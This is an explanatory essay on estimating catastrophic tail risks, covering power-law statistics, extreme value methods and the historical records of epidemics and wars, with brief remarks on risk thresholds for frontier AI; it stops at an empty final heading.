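# Estimating the tail risks of catastrophes and setting safety thresholds

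## Fat tails, tail risk and safety thresholds

Tail risk is the probability and size of harm from rare events at the extreme end of a distribution, such as the worst flood in a thousand years or a pandemic that kills tens of millions. In some domains the extremes hardly affect the total, so a few years of records are enough to plan by. In others a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and planners can learn very little from ordinary years.

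Deaths from falls hardly vary from one year to the next. *Global, regional, and national burden of falls from 1990 to 2021* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) puts the world total at 407,768 in 1990 and 802,803 in 2021. The total nearly doubled over those thirty-one years, but this was growth of only about 2 per cent a year, mainly because the population grew and aged. The age-adjusted death rate declined from 10.9 to 9.9 per 100,000. Estimates of the total differ somewhat (the National Safety Council, an American non-profit body, gives 739,089 deaths for 2021), but one year's total could probably have been used to predict the next year's quite closely.

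In an ordinary year, influenza kills about 389,000 people, fewer than falls do, according to Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020). The pandemic that began in 1918 killed between 17.4 million and 100 million. Even on the highest estimates, the flu pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 together killed 8.4 million, less than half the lowest estimate for 1918. That lowest estimate is below the death tolls of HIV/AIDS (about 33 million) and COVID-19 (27 million) in Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023). A planner who looked only at ordinary years would rank falls as twice as dangerous as influenza, and would be badly wrong over a century.

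The difference is that one person's infection can spread to others, whereas one person's fall does not cause others. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that independent local impacts average out, while connected ones reinforce each other and cascade, producing extreme totals. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, criticise policy papers for treating average deaths from epidemics and from falls off ladders as comparable.

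### Risk as a curve

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows international standards in defining risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A single likelihood and severity rarely capture a risk, because the same hazard can cause harm of many sizes. A fuller description gives the probability that the harm X exceeds x, for every size x. This is called the survival function and written P(X > x). Plotted against x, it starts at or near 1 and falls towards zero, and the far right-hand part of the curve is the tail.

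In a thin-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls exponentially or faster. The standard example is the normal distribution, the bell curve that describes human height fairly well. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives the chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the average as 0.00135 and more than six above it as about one in a billion, so doubling the distance makes the event more than a million times rarer.

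A fat-tailed distribution sinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of x:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α), for large x.

The exponent α is the tail index, and the smaller it is, the fatter the tail. Doubling the size of the event divides its chance by 2^α, and it does so wherever on the tail one starts, so that the step from one thousand deaths to two thousand costs the same factor as the step from one million to two million. With α = 1, an event twice as large is only half as likely. (The exact definition multiplies the power by a slowly varying function L(x), meaning one for which L(kx)/L(x) tends to 1 as x grows, for any positive k. This leaves the curve free to take any shape in the middle, provided the power law takes over far out.)

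Thin and fat tails also differ in how a very bad total is likely to come about. Taleb gives the example of two people picked at random whose heights add up to 4.1 metres. Both are almost certainly around 2.05 metres tall. If two randomly picked people instead have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is nearly everything for one of them and about a thousand dollars for the other. Under the bell curve, a three-standard-deviation event has a chance of 0.00135, so two independent ones have a joint chance of about 1.8 in a million, some 1,800 times the chance of a single six-standard-deviation event. Under a power law with α = 1 and the same starting chance of 0.00135, one event of twice the size has a chance of 0.000675, about 370 times the chance of two events of the original size.

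When a fat-tailed total is surprisingly large, one huge item most likely explains it. Probabilists call this the catastrophe principle. The thin-tailed counterpart is the conspiracy principle, which *Clustering of large deviations events in heavy-tailed moving average processes* (2025) describes as a rare outcome needing all the random inputs to shift together, as though they had "conspired". The difference matters to insurers because pooling many policies works only if large losses come from many claims and not from one.

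Taleb points out that bad events tend to be less frequent under fat tails. Under a bell curve, 68 per cent of observations lie within one standard deviation of the average. When the tails are as fat as those in financial markets, for instance, the share rises to between 75 and 95 per cent. A fat-tailed domain can therefore look calmer than a thin-tailed one for long periods.

### Which averages exist

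With a fat enough tail some familiar statistics stop existing, in the sense that the sum defining them never settles on a finite value. The moment of order p is the average of X^p. Order 1 gives the mean. Order 2 goes into the variance, and so into the standard deviation and most textbook margins of error. For a power-law tail the rule is

E[X^p] is finite if and only if p < α,

where E stands for the average over the whole distribution. The reason is easiest to see for the mean. Take α = 1 and divide the possible death tolls into bands: 1,000 to 10,000, then 10,000 to 100,000, and so on upwards. Each band is ten times less likely than the one below it, but the events in it are ten times larger, so every band adds the same amount to the average, and if the bands never end the average is infinite. With α = 2 each band adds a tenth of what the band below added, and the sum converges. With α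 = 0.5 each band adds about three times as much as the last.

| Tail index α | An event ten times as large is rarer by a factor of | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | finite | finite |
| 1.5 | about 32 | finite | infinite |
| 1 | 10 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.5 | about 3 | infinite | infinite |

Cirillo and Taleb note that no epidemic can kill more people than are alive, which in 2020 meant 7.7 billion, so the infinite mean number of deaths is only apparent. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) accepts the same bound but argues that the main difficulty is that the largest events are too few for the data to show the shape of the tail, so the estimated average depends on the model used. An "infinite mean" is therefore best read as a warning that the true average, though finite, comes in large part from events bigger than any on record. This is also why an average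 over past events tends to be too low.

Terms in this field are used inconsistently. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) classes every fat-tailed distribution as long-tailed and every long-tailed one as heavy-tailed, but not the reverse. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, is heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed in the strict power-law sense, and all its moments are finite. Even so, according to Taleb, a log-normal with high variance behaves much like a very fat-tailed distribution. Some papers use ξ = 1/α instead of α, so that a larger value means a fatter tail.

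### Known odds, unknown odds and surprises

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows the curve. Often nobody does, and there are degrees of ignorance. Imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are either all yellow or all black. The odds of drawing a red ball are known to be one in three. The chance of drawing a yellow one depends on how somebody filled the urn, which can't be seen from outside. The economist Frank Knight distinguished these two cases in 1921, and economists still call the second, where the odds themselves are unknown, Knightian uncertainty. Ignorance is deeper still when something may happen that nobody has thought of, such as drawing an object that is not a ball.

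Next year's deaths from falls are close to the red ball. The death toll of the next great pandemic is more like the yellow one, because people know what kind of event it would be and can argue about the tail index. Events that nobody has thought of are not on the curve. Taleb calls these black swans, events that fall outside what people expect and can model and that have large consequences. Whether an event counts as one depends on the observer. The September 11 attacks, for example, surprised the victims but not the attackers. Taleb distinguishes black swans from grey swans, which are very large and very rare but consistent with the model in use. An event that is grey to someone using a power law may be black to someone using a bell curve.

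Fat tails and black swans are separate problems, but fat tails make black swans worse because a surprise can do far more damage when nothing limits its size. Situations in which the odds are unknown or the list of outcomes is incomplete are commonly called deep uncertainty, and much of the argument about catastrophic risk concerns them. Better statistics can help when the unknown is a tail index, but they can do little about an outcome missing from the list.

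### Catastrophe and ruin

A catastrophe is a single event that does great harm relative to the size of the whole system exposed to it, whether that system is a town or the human species. Ruin is a loss from which the system cannot recover. The standard example, which Taleb and colleagues borrow from insurance mathematics, is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and can no longer bet. Their biological example is the extinction of a species.

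Catastrophe and ruin differ more often than the words suggest. The Black Death killed 50 to 60 per cent of Europe's population in six years, according to estimates collected by Our World in Data. Because Europe recovered, this was a catastrophe for Europe but not ruin, though it was ruin for the households it wiped out. A statement about ruin is incomplete unless it names the system, because whether a loss is recoverable depends on who suffers it.

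Repeated exposure also affects the risk of ruin differently from the risk of recoverable losses. A gambler who can always come back may reasonably look at average winnings over many rounds, but one who can be ruined has to survive every round. If each exposure carries an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin, the cumulative chance is about 10 per cent after a thousand exposures and 63 per cent after ten thousand. It keeps rising towards certainty as exposures continue, provided the chance per exposure does not fall.

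### What a safety threshold requires

A safety threshold is a stated limit beyond which an activity must stop, or may continue only with further safeguards. A risk threshold is a safety threshold set on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues describe it as a limit on the level of estimated risk that is acceptable. In their example from American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The simplest such rule requires the survival function P(X > x) to stay below some number p at a chosen level of harm x. The rule limits only the tail of the distribution, so applying it requires an estimate of that tail.

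Experience alone seldom shows whether a risk meets a safety threshold. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. And where the tail is fat, similar records can come from a risk that meets the limit or one that exceeds it. Suppose that accidents killing more than 1,000 people have a chance of one in a hundred each year, and that a regulator wants the yearly chance of one killing more than a million to stay below one in a million. If the tail exponent α is 2, that chance is one in a hundred million, a hundredth of the limit. If α is 1, it is one in a hundred thousand, ten times the limit. The regulator probably couldn't tell which value is right from a century of records, because in either case they would most likely include no accident with more than 10,000 deaths.

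The difficulty is greater for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because the harms that worry people most have no long historical record. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to defining thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Koessler and colleagues found that companies were defining these limits by what a model can do rather than by how much harm to expect from it. Such a limit, called a capability threshold, is a level of ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. It serves as a proxy for risk, which nobody can yet estimate reliably.

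The first question is how large the tail is, and how far anyone can know this from theory, past records, engineering calculations, expert judgement or tests. The second, which would remain even if we knew the tail's exact size, is whether any chance of catastrophe, however small, should rule out an action. Taleb and colleagues hold that it should when the harm is systemic and irreversible, and that no benefit can then offset it. An aviation regulator who sets a threshold of one in a billion accepts some chance of disaster, but a plane crash is a local harm, and Taleb and colleagues leave local harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The disagreement is over what to do when everything could be lost and the probability is tiny, disputed or both.

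## Why samples understate fat-tailed risks

When the tail is fat, the average of past losses is usually lower than the true mean, even if the records are complete and accurate. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with a smallest loss of 1 and a tail index α of 1.1, so that P(X > x) = x^(−1.1) for every x above 1. The mean is α/(α − 1), which is 11, but half of all losses are below 1.9 and 93 per cent are below the mean.

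Losses above a level x supply a share x^(1−α) of the mean, and the worst fraction p of losses begins at x = p^(−1/α). The worst fraction p therefore supplies a share of

p^(1 − 1/α).

With α = 1.1, the worst 1 per cent of losses make up 66 per cent of the mean, and the worst 0.1 per cent make up 53 per cent. In an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, they make up 5.6 per cent and 0.8 per cent.

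The worst 0.1 per cent of losses are those above about 534, and they account for more than half of the mean. A record of 100 losses has a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) of containing none of them.

If a thousand planners each had a separate record of 100 losses from this distribution, about 905 of them would have no loss above 534 in their records, and their sample means would average 5.1, less than half the true mean of 11. The other 95 would have at least one such loss, and their sample means would average about 67. The average across all thousand would equal the true mean. The sample mean is unbiased whenever the true mean exists, so Taleb is speaking loosely when he calls it biased under fat tails. It is too low in most samples and far too high in a few. A real planner has only one record, and its mean is probably too low.

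Longer records help only slowly. Taleb splits the mean into a visible part, from losses up to the largest yet observed, and a hidden part, from anything larger. With α = 1.1, the hidden part averages 63 per cent of the mean after 100 losses, 51 per cent after 1,000 and 27 per cent after a million. For the exponential distribution, it averages 5 per cent after 100 losses.

After 100 losses, the chance that the next one sets a new record is 1 in 101 under either distribution, but the size of the new record differs. With α = 1.1, it is on average 11 times the old one, although the median is 1.9 times. With an exponential distribution whose mean is 1, a new record exceeds the old one by 1 on average, however high the old one was. For this reason, Taleb objects to planning for the worst event so far, such as the Paris flood of 1910. He traces this criticism to the Roman poet Lucretius, who described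 people assuming that the tallest mountain they had seen was the tallest there could be.

If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the sample mean tends to climb as more data come in. With α = 0.5, a record ten times as long typically has an average ten times as high. Any finite record still has a finite average, so a finite average is no evidence that the true mean is finite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give a simple example: if U is a number picked at random between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean. They also collect published estimates of α, which run from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and from 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents, with a value of about 0.7 for some windstorm losses.

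### What an empty record allows

Sometimes the event in question has never happened. Suppose that n trials (years, flights or reactor starts) have passed without one, and that each carries the same independent chance p. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper limit. If p were any higher, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty.

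A century without a disaster is compatible with a yearly chance of up to 3 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million years without a disaster. The same arithmetic applies when testers send queries to a language model and get no harmful replies.

The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true chance may be far lower. For the planner with 100 losses and none above 534, the limit is 3 per cent, thirty times the true chance of 0.1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the trials are alike and independent, which is doubtful when the technology or its users keep changing. It covers only how often an event happens, and a clean record gives no information about how bad the first one would be.

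### Uncertainty about the parameters

Even someone who knows the right family of distributions has to estimate its parameters, and allowing for error in those estimates makes the tail fatter. Suppose a loss follows a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of either 0.5 or 1.5, with even odds. In the first case, a loss of 6 is twelve standard deviations from the mean, and a loss that large is practically impossible. In the second, it is four standard deviations away, and the chance is about 1 in 32,000. The average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 63,000. An analyst who used the midpoint, a standard deviation of 1, would put the chance at about one in a billion. The errors don't cancel because a larger standard deviation raises the tail probability by far more than a smaller one can lower it.

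In practice the variance could take any value in a continuous range. If the analyst knows the mean, has n observations and starts with no particular view about the variance, averaging the bell curve over the plausible variances gives a Student-t distribution with n degrees of freedom. Its tail falls as x^(−n), which is a power law with α = n. With ten observations, the chance of landing more than three estimated standard deviations above the mean is 0.0067, five times the bell-curve figure. The chance of landing more than six above is about 1 in 15,000, compared with one in a billion under the bell curve. With 100 observations, the chance beyond six is only about 16 times the bell-curve figure. These higher probabilities are what someone with limited data should expect, even though the process that produces the losses is no more dangerous than before.

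Uncertainty about α works the same way. If α is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the chance that a loss above some cut-off exceeds 1,000 times that cut-off is about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of this comes from the possibility that α is 1. For large enough losses, the fattest tail that remains plausible accounts for almost all of the estimated probability. The economist Martin Weitzman based a theorem about catastrophic climate damage on this effect.

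### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that models the largest observations instead of the typical ones. The Dutch have used it to set the height of dykes, which depends on the highest sea level rather than the average.

The analyst first chooses a high cut-off u and sets aside every observation below it. For a large class of distributions, the amounts by which the remaining observations exceed u follow a single family of curves more and more closely as u rises. This is the generalised Pareto distribution:

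P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The parameter β sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ sets the fatness of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, the tail stops at a finite size. The analyst finds the values of ξ and β that make the observed excesses most probable, and calculates α from ξ. To extrapolate, the analyst multiplies the fitted formula by the share of all events that exceeded the cut-off.

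In the Pareto example, the ten largest of 100 losses typically lie above about 8.1. A perfect fit to them would give ξ = 0.91 and β = 7.4. The estimated chance of a loss above 534 would then be 0.1 × (1 + 0.91 × 526/7.4)^(−1.1), or 0.001. This is the correct probability, even though the sample most likely contains no loss close to that size.

A quicker route to α is the Hill estimator. Divide each loss above the cut-off by the cut-off, take natural logarithms, average them and invert the result:

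α ≈ 1 / (average of ln(x/u)).

Suppose the cut-off is 10 and the losses above it are 12, 15, 25, 60 and 400. The natural logarithms of the losses divided by the cut-off average 1.40, and α is the reciprocal, about 0.72. If the largest loss was really 4,000 but was recorded with a zero missing, correcting it raises the average loss from 102 to 822 but only lowers α to 0.54. α is less sensitive to such errors, which helps when the data are old death tolls.

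An estimate of α from a handful of extremes is still very uncertain. The standard error of the Hill estimate is about α/√k, where k is the number of observations above the cut-off. For the ten largest losses in the Pareto example, the standard error is 0.35. A change of that size in α moves the estimated chance of a loss above 534 from 1 in 1,000 to either 1 in 230 or 1 in 4,300, depending on the direction.

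Taleb recommends estimating α first and calculating the mean from it. In his simulations with α = 1.2, this worked better than averaging the losses. But when α is close to 1, the calculated mean is unstable too. With all 100 losses from the Pareto example, the standard error of α is 0.11. An estimate of 1.21, one standard error too high, implies a mean of 5.8, while an estimate of 0.99, one standard error too low, implies no finite mean.

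Lowering the cut-off keeps more data but lets in ordinary events that may follow a different curve. Analysts usually plot the Hill estimate against the number of observations kept and look for a flat stretch. Chen and Wang suggest the top 1 to 5 per cent of the sample as a rough guide. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the plot flattens near the top 5 per cent, at an α of 0.85, but a plot for AT&T's shares has no flat stretch. The guide is hard to follow for historical catastrophes because there are so few of them. Cirillo and Taleb kept about a third of the 72 epidemics they studied, whereas 5 per cent would have been three or four events.

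A maximum-to-sum plot helps assess whether the mean is finite, which is worth checking before estimating it. The analyst takes the events in order and, after each one, divides the largest so far by the total so far. This ratio goes to zero if the mean is finite, because the total grows faster than the largest event, but not if α is below 1. Raising the size of each event to the power p beforehand tests the moment of order p in the same way. Cirillo and Taleb found that the ratio for epidemic deaths did not approach zero, and took this as a sign that the mean is infinite.

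Even when the mean is finite, the ratio of the largest event to the total may shrink only over a very long record. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, drew artificial samples of 72 events from a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, and could not distinguish their plots of this ratio from the plot for real epidemics. For a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, whose mean is 11, the ratio in the long run falls only as n^(−0.09), so a record a thousand times longer would roughly halve it. Cirillo and Taleb also plotted the average excess over a rising cut-off, which should form a straight line if the tail is a power law. Corral objects that this average is infinite when α is below 1, so the plot has no finite value to estimate.

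### Harms with an upper bound

An α below 1 can't describe the whole tail when the harm has an upper limit, as deaths do. Chen and Wang warn that simply cutting the curve off at the limit, or giving it a thinner end, can produce varying or even misleading results. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) introduced a transformation that respects the limit and still allows researchers to use extreme value theory. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) describes the general form of this transformation.

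Let L be the smallest harm counted and H the largest possible. Each observed harm y becomes

z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

With L at 1,000 deaths and H at 7.7 billion, the world's population in 2020, the transformation changes an epidemic's death toll from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. It therefore barely changes any toll in the historical record, but it increases tolls much more as they approach H. The death of half the world's population becomes 5.3 billion, that of 99 per cent becomes 35 billion, and that of everyone becomes infinity.

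Since z has no upper limit, the analyst can fit a generalised Pareto distribution to it even if α turns out to be below 1. Reversing the transformation then gives a tail for y that stops at H and has a finite mean. Taleb and Cirillo call this the shadow mean, because it is not immediately visible in the data. Above a cut-off u it equals

u + (H − u) e^s s^α Γ(1 − α, s), with s = αβ/H,

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which standard software can compute. For Cirillo and Taleb's epidemics it is almost one and a half times the sample mean above the same cut-off.

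The transformation also fixes the shape of the tail between the worst event on record and the limit, where there are no data. Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, argues that nothing justifies this shape over others. He kept Cirillo and Taleb's α of 0.62 and their cut-off of 200,000 deaths, and varied only how the tail ends. Their transformation gave a mean of 25.7 million deaths above the cut-off, while a power law truncated at the world's population gave 17.9 million. An exponential decline gave 12.5 million when its scale was half the population and 2.6 million when its scale was a hundredth. The lowest figure is the least plausible because a hundredth of the population is about 80 million people, and the Black Death probably killed more than that. The other three estimates still differ by up to a factor of about two.

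Taleb and Cirillo say that a sharp cut-off gives a higher mean than their method, especially when α is below 1, whereas Corral finds that it gives a lower one. The mathematics supports Corral. For a pure power law with a distant limit, the transformed mean divided by the sharply cut mean is about Γ(2 − α)/α, where Γ is now the ordinary gamma function. This ratio is above 1 for every α below 1. Corral attributes the difference to the transformation piling up probability just below the limit, so that near-total extinction becomes more likely than a disaster in a similarly wide range of somewhat smaller sizes, a result he calls unphysical.

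Corral concludes that calculating a mean is pointless here and that people should measure the risk in some other way. One option is the chance of exceeding a given size. With the same α and cut-off, the chance that an epidemic kills more than 100 million people is about 2.2 per cent under the transformation and 2.0 per cent under the sharp cut-off, although the two means differ by over 40 per cent. A safety threshold that caps P(X > x) uses only this probability, which depends less than the mean on the choice of method, provided x is well below the upper limit on X.

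### When a fitted tail overstates the risk

Data can fit a power law well even when the true distribution has a different tail. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested 24 data sets that people had thought followed power laws, from city populations to the severity of terrorist attacks. They rejected the power law for seven. For most of the other 17, a log-normal was also plausible, and they could rule out the log-normal for only one of the 24. In their simulations, samples of about 100 were too small to tell the distributions apart, and even data from an exponential distribution passed as a power law. They also warn that two curves that look the same over the range of the data can give enormously different estimates far out in the tail.

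Distributions fitted to the same epidemic data can imply very different risks of extreme death tolls. Corral's log-normal fits the list of 72 epidemics at least as well as a power law does, and it implies that about 0.25 per cent of epidemics that kill more than 1,000 people would kill more than a billion. His power-law fit, with a cut-off near 33,000 deaths and an α of 0.34, implies 1.7 per cent, nearly seven times as many. Cirillo and Taleb's higher cut-off, with an α of 0.62, implies about 0.4 per cent, so raising the cut-off closes most of the gap between the power law and the log-normal. A log-normal would also be expected to produce an α that rises with the cut-off, because its tail gets steadily steeper.

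Some tails eventually fall off faster than a power law. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with an exponential decline at the far end fits data on Californian earthquakes, forest fires and solar flares clearly better than a pure power law. The reason is often physical. Taleb and Cirillo note that the available energy limits the harm an earthquake can do. Similarly, the size of the forest limits how much a fire can burn.

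Suppose that in the Pareto example no loss can exceed 10,000. The true mean is then 6.6. An analyst who estimated α perfectly but didn't know about the limit would calculate a mean of 11, which is two-thirds too high, while an ordinary sample mean would most likely still be too low. A record of 100 losses would provide almost no evidence of the limit, because even without one there would be a 99.6 per cent chance that no loss in the record exceeded 10,000. The analyst would have to learn about the limit from the physics or biology of the hazard.

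## What the record of wars, epidemics and cyber losses shows

### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb's list of 72 epidemics runs from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The average toll is 4.9 million, but the median is 76,000. Four epidemics (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the Spanish flu and HIV/AIDS) account for 82 per cent of the deaths. Without the Black Death, the average would fall to 3.0 million.

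Cirillo and Taleb estimated α at 0.62 (ξ = 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52) from the 25 epidemics that reached their cut-off of 200,000 deaths. Two standard errors either way on ξ gives a range for α of about 0.4 to 1.7. A finite mean is therefore possible, as they concede in a footnote, but the variance would still be infinite.

They estimate a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the cut-off, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. When smaller epidemics are included, the shadow mean is 7 million and the sample mean is 4.9 million. These shadow means look too low by their own method. With their ξ and their β of 1.17 million, the formula gives about 57 million above the cut-off and about 20 million overall. It gives 20.1 million above the cut-off only with a β of 0.21 million, which is the value for the curve covering all 72 epidemics.

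Old death tolls are unreliable, so they made 10,000 copies of the data, changing each toll at random by up to 20 per cent in either direction. ξ averaged 1.62 with a standard deviation of 0.10 and always stayed above 1, as it did when they deleted between one and seven epidemics at random. A margin of 20 per cent is narrow, since their highest estimate for the Spanish flu is about six times their lowest. Still, the standard error of ξ is 0.52, five times the standard deviation across the altered copies, so the small number of large epidemics is probably a bigger problem than the quality of the counts.

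The list includes COVID-19 with 133,500 deaths, its toll in April 2020, which was below the cut-off. With the later estimate of 27 million deaths, it would rank fifth.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger set of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with known death tolls for 182. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and treatments cut many later epidemics short. They measured intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population, rather than total deaths. Their fit gave ξ = 1.40, or α = 0.71, a tail nearly as fat despite the different data and measure. The result held up when they randomly altered each observation by up to 50 per cent.

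The two studies differ more over frequency. Marani and colleagues found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the centuries, so they let the rate change while keeping the distribution of intensities fixed. Around 1918, an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu could be expected once in 91 years. At the rate of 2000 to 2019, it would be expected once in 400 years, with a 95 per cent interval of 332 to 489. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they think recent trends could bring about, it would be expected once in 127 years.

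They estimate that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 occurs about once in 59 years, which would give a person who lives to 100 an 82 per cent chance of experiencing one. The paper's summary puts the lifetime chance of a pandemic similar to COVID-19 at 38 per cent, but that figure is for a pandemic eight times as intense, which is how intense they assume COVID-19 would have been without countermeasures.

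In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues estimated that pandemics killing most of humanity would now occur less than 12,000 years apart on average, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year. Killing half the world in a year would require a pandemic almost ninety times as intense as the Spanish flu, the most extreme event in their data. The estimate depends on the power law holding between those two intensities.

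### The dispute over forecasting COVID-19

In March 2020 the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned in an essay for the news site STAT that governments were making major decisions without reliable data. As an illustration rather than a firm forecast, he calculated that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1 per cent of the population caught Covid-19 and 0.3 per cent of those infected died. More than a million Americans eventually died of the disease. The essay also included a pessimistic scenario, which he did not endorse, of more than 40 million deaths worldwide.

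Later that year Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, criticised models that had erred in the other direction, for instance by greatly overestimating how many hospital beds New York would need. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions and groupthink, among other causes. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* that it was a mistake to ask for a single number, and that a bad forecast was no reason to think the danger was small.

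Ioannidis and his co-authors agreed with the other side that forecasters should give whole distributions instead of single numbers. In the tail fitted to epidemic deaths, half of the epidemics that reach 200,000 deaths kill fewer than about 1.7 million people, but the mean toll is in the tens of millions, so no single forecast could be close to both the median and the mean.

Ioannidis disagreed with Cirillo and Taleb about which past outbreaks COVID-19 should be compared with. He argued that thousands of outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths probably never entered the historical record, which would make Cirillo and Taleb's list of 72 epidemics a selection of the worst. They replied that extreme value theory ignores whatever lies below the cut-off. This is correct for the shape of the tail. If historians had missed 648 small epidemics, so that the full list had 720, the tail exponent α would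 be the same, and so would the number of large epidemics per century. But the chance that any given epidemic reaches 200,000 deaths would drop from 35 per cent to 3.5 per cent. The omission therefore matters a great deal when judging whether a new outbreak will become large, though it hardly affects planning for the next hundred years.

### Wars

Cirillo and Taleb's study of violent conflict covers 565 events between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Most are wars, but the list also includes the killings under Stalin and Mao. For the 331 events above 25,000 deaths, ξ is 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12, so α is about 0.67. Scaling each toll to the 2015 world population, with a cut-off of 145,000, gives an α of 0.63.

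For the raw death tolls, the paper reports only that the shadow mean is between 1.6 and 7.5 times the sample mean. For the scaled tolls, it gives the ratio at several cut-offs.

| Cut-off (scaled deaths) | Shadow mean (millions) | Sample mean (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36.8 | 12.8 | 2.88 |
| 100,000 | 36.8 | 15.2 | 2.43 |
| 145,000 | 36.9 | 17.7 | 2.08 |
| 300,000 | 44.1 | 22.6 | 1.95 |
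| 500,000 | 56.5 | 28.8 | 1.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 65.5 | 39.5 | 1.85 |

The ratios of shadow mean to sample mean at the lowest cut-offs are hard to accept, and a ratio of roughly two is more believable. The sample means imply that about 28 per cent of the conflicts with more than 50,000 deaths had fewer than 145,000. If the shadow mean above 145,000 is 36.9 million, including those smaller conflicts should lower it to about 26.5 million, but the fitted value hardly changes. With a shadow mean of 26.5 million, the ratio at the 50,000 cut-off would be about 2.1 instead of 2.88.

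Many of the death tolls are guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million. Historians long inferred the deaths from a fall in the tax census, but the count may have fallen partly because there were fewer tax collectors left to carry it out. Some events are also large because historians group many campaigns under one name, as with the Mongol invasions. Dividing those into separate wars would make the tail thinner. Cirillo and Taleb considered splitting long conflicts into 25-year pieces but found no reason to prefer 25 years to 17. Instead, they checked the fit by redrawing the data at random 100,000 times, and ξ was 1 or less in under 0.5 per cent of the draws.

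No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, and some scholars take this "long peace" as evidence that the risk of major war has fallen. Cirillo and Taleb reply that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one is weak evidence. If such conflicts occur at random, there is a 52 per cent chance of a gap at least that long. With scaled death tolls, the average gap is 35 years and the chance is 18 per cent, still too high to be evidence of a change by the usual statistical standards.

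Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, put the question to a narrower and cleaner data set. It contains the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counts only battle deaths, which gives the Second World War 16.6 million instead of the 73 million on Cirillo and Taleb's list. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, describes the same analysis. A power law with α = 0.53 fits the 51 largest wars, and new wars begin at random about every 1.9 years. (He reports an exponent of 1.53, but that is for the probability density, which falls one power faster than the survival function.)

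He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by battle deaths, with at least 26,625. Between 1823 and 1939 a large war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the drop, he kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the sizes on record. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories there was a stretch of 64 years with five large wars or fewer. In 11 per cent there was a burst like that of 1914 to 1939, which had ten large wars.

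Clauset then estimated that, with one large war every 12.8 years, the peace would have to last another hundred years from 2003 to be convincing evidence of a change. With no large wars at all, it would have taken only a few decades less, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has already led to one. Assuming nothing has changed, he estimates a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

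This doesn't prove that the risk is unchanged. The frequency of large wars did halve after 1939, and a test that needs more than 160 years to confirm such a drop will miss many real improvements. Clauset says he can rule out only a dramatic shift. Nuclear deterrence or trade may have made large wars rarer, but the argument for this has to rest on how deterrence and trade work, because counting wars can't yet settle the question.

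The answer also depends on how deaths are adjusted for population. Dividing deaths by world population makes old wars look worse and nearly always produces a downward trend. Clauset objects that this assumes a war in Yemen would kill more people if Canada had a larger population. But a larger and better-connected world can lose more people in one war. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could reach Gaul but could not affect Australia.

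### From wars to extinction

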